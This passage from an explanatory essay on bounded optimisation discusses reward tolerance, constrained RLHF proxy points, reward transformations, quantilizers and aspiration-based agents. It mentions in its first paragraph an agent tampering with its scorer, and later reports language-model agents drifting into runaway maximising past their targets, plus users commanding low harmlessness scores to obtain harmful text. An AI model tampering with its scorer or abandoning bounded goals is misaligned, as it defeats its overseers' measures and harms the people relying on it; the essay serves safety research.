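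Training with a reward for closeness to the target loses some of this protection. The objective −(r − c)² can never exceed zero, but the system still maximises it, so it always gains by getting closer to the target. A capable agent might measure its result repeatedly or tamper with the scorer to be sure of an exact match.

A tolerance removes the incentive for ever greater accuracy. Suppose every response in the commanded band earns 1 and every other response earns 0, with a KL penalty of weight β. The optimum multiplies the probability of each response in the band by

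e^(1/β) / (q · e^(1/β) + 1 − q)

This factor is always below 1/q. With q = 1/5 and β = 0.25, it is 4.7, and 93 per cent of the responses land in the band. As β approaches zero, the factor approaches 5 and the result approaches ideal conditioning. If developers drop the penalty, training may settle on any response in the band, including one that the original model would almost never write. The protection comes from keeping the model close to its ordinary behaviour, and a bounded reward adds little without that.

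Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) combined the two ideas in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched the person's actual line, and another measured whether the intent was the same, such as asking a question. They used an average of other measures of text quality and variety as the true quality. When they maximised either reward, true quality rose and then fell. They call the reward at the turning point the proxy point.

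The most successful method kept the model as close as possible to the original while requiring each average reward to equal its proxy point. During training, it raised the weight on a reward that was below its target and lowered the weight, below zero if necessary, on a reward that was above. Both averages ended up close to their targets, and true quality was higher than with ordinary PPO. Setting the targets 10 per cent higher or lower reduced true quality. Another version, which penalised the squared distance from the targets, did less well than the best constrained methods.

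This is direct evidence that stopping at an intermediate reward can beat maximising it, though it comes from one small model and one task. Finding the proxy point also required some measure of true quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used the method as a baseline with a learned reward model, running the search several times and keeping the most cautious point. A user of a reward-conditioned model could look for the proxy point without retraining by having people rate samples at several commanded levels. The targets in Moskovitz's method apply to averages, so individual responses can still score far above them.

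A less strict option is to let the reward keep rising, but more and more slowly. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues replaced a harmlessness reward r with log(1 + r) when it was above zero and doubled it when it was below zero. Under a KL penalty of weight 0.25, a reward of 3 would normally multiply a response's probability by e¹², or about 163,000, relative to a reward of zero. With the logarithm, the factor is 4⁴, or 256. Another language model rated the resulting 2-billion-parameter model more harmless than one trained on the plain sum of rewards in 75 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties. But removing only the logarithm made just a modest difference, and the goal remains unbounded because a higher original reward always gives a higher transformed reward.

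### Who sets the level

A reward command limits a model only while somebody keeps the commanded reward low. Yang and colleagues warned that people could misuse Rewards-in-Context, and their example of forged identity documents shows how. A user who finds the middle setting too weak can type a larger number, and someone who wants harmful text can command a low harmlessness score.

Control tokens are easier to restrict than numbers written as text. A developer who wanted a bounded assistant could delete the highest reward tokens, as Lu and colleagues suggested doing with the Quark tokens that stand for the most toxic text. With numbers, the developer would have to check each input and block values outside the allowed range, including any that a user hides in the prompt. Neither measure helps much once the model's weights are public, because anyone can fine-tune the model on new labels.

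The developer also has a reason to raise the commanded level. In the table of commanded bands, moving from the top fifth to the middle fifth lowers average true quality by 0.84, or about 1.1 standard deviations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimisation as a safety measure because it loses too much performance for the safety it adds. It restricts an agent's planning and execution everywhere, including where strong optimisation would be safe. The paper also cites experiments in which limiting how far ahead language-model agents plan prevented them from exploiting rewards over several steps, without the same general loss of performance.

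That objection is strongest against commanding the same low reward for every task. A user can instead command a higher reward for a mathematics problem that a program can check and a lower one for advice that nobody can verify. To do this well, the user needs to know where the scorer is reliable, and that knowledge would also make maximising safer.

### Long tasks

The limit can grow quickly when an agent takes many actions. If each of 20 actions comes from the top fifth of ordinary actions, the limit for the whole sequence is 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. According to MIRI's summary, quantilizers behave poorly when the same situation repeats. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions.

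Commanding the total reward for a whole task avoids the multiplication if the task is deterministic, because the band then consists of complete sequences of actions and the factor 1/q applies once. When outcomes are partly random, an unlucky step may leave only a few unusual ways to reach the commanded total. An agent that follows its command will then favour them, and the factors can multiply again.

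Language models can also lose track of a bounded goal over many steps. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku in simple simulations lasting 100 steps. In one, the model chose how much to add to a quantity at each step to keep it near a target despite random changes. Both models mostly succeeded in this one.

With two such quantities, both models showed runaway behaviour. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both sensibly at first. At step 42 it began adding to the second quantity, which was already above its target of 100 and finished 227 above it. In another run, the model increased the amount it added by 5 at nearly every turn, until it was adding 325 at a time and the quantity was more than 10,000 above the target. In a related task, where the models should have balanced two growing totals, they often raised one and neglected the other. A hint about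 balance in the instructions reduced these failures but did not eliminate them.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the models may copy the pattern of their own recent actions instead of following the instructions, or that they may fall back on maximising when uncertain. If copying is the cause, a reward command would face the same difficulty, because it is also a short input followed by a growing record. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because neither model was trained with the kind of reward labels described here. Both models are also small and date from 2024, and the paper gives example runs but no overall failure rates.

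*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent that keeps its bounded goal throughout a task. The user specifies a set of acceptable results, called an aspiration. For example, a shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. Before acting, the agent works backwards from the end of the task to find which average results are possible from each situation. It then chooses actions that keep the expected total inside the set, and after each action it updates the goal for the remaining steps.

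With a single quantity, the basic idea is to choose randomly between two plans. If one plan gives an average total of 2 and the other an average of 10, following the second with probability 3/8 gives an average of 5. The guarantee covers only this average, so an agent that mixed the plans this way might never produce a 5 in a single run. Reward commands have the same gap between calibration error and spread.

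Usually many plans satisfy the aspiration, and Dima and colleagues use that freedom to prefer cautious actions. A reward-conditioned model instead chooses among the ways of reaching a level according to how common they were in its training data. The agent from Dima and colleagues also handles several quantities at once without combining them into one reward. However, the guarantee requires a finite model of the environment that gives the probability of every outcome of every action, and nobody has such a model for open-ended language tasks.
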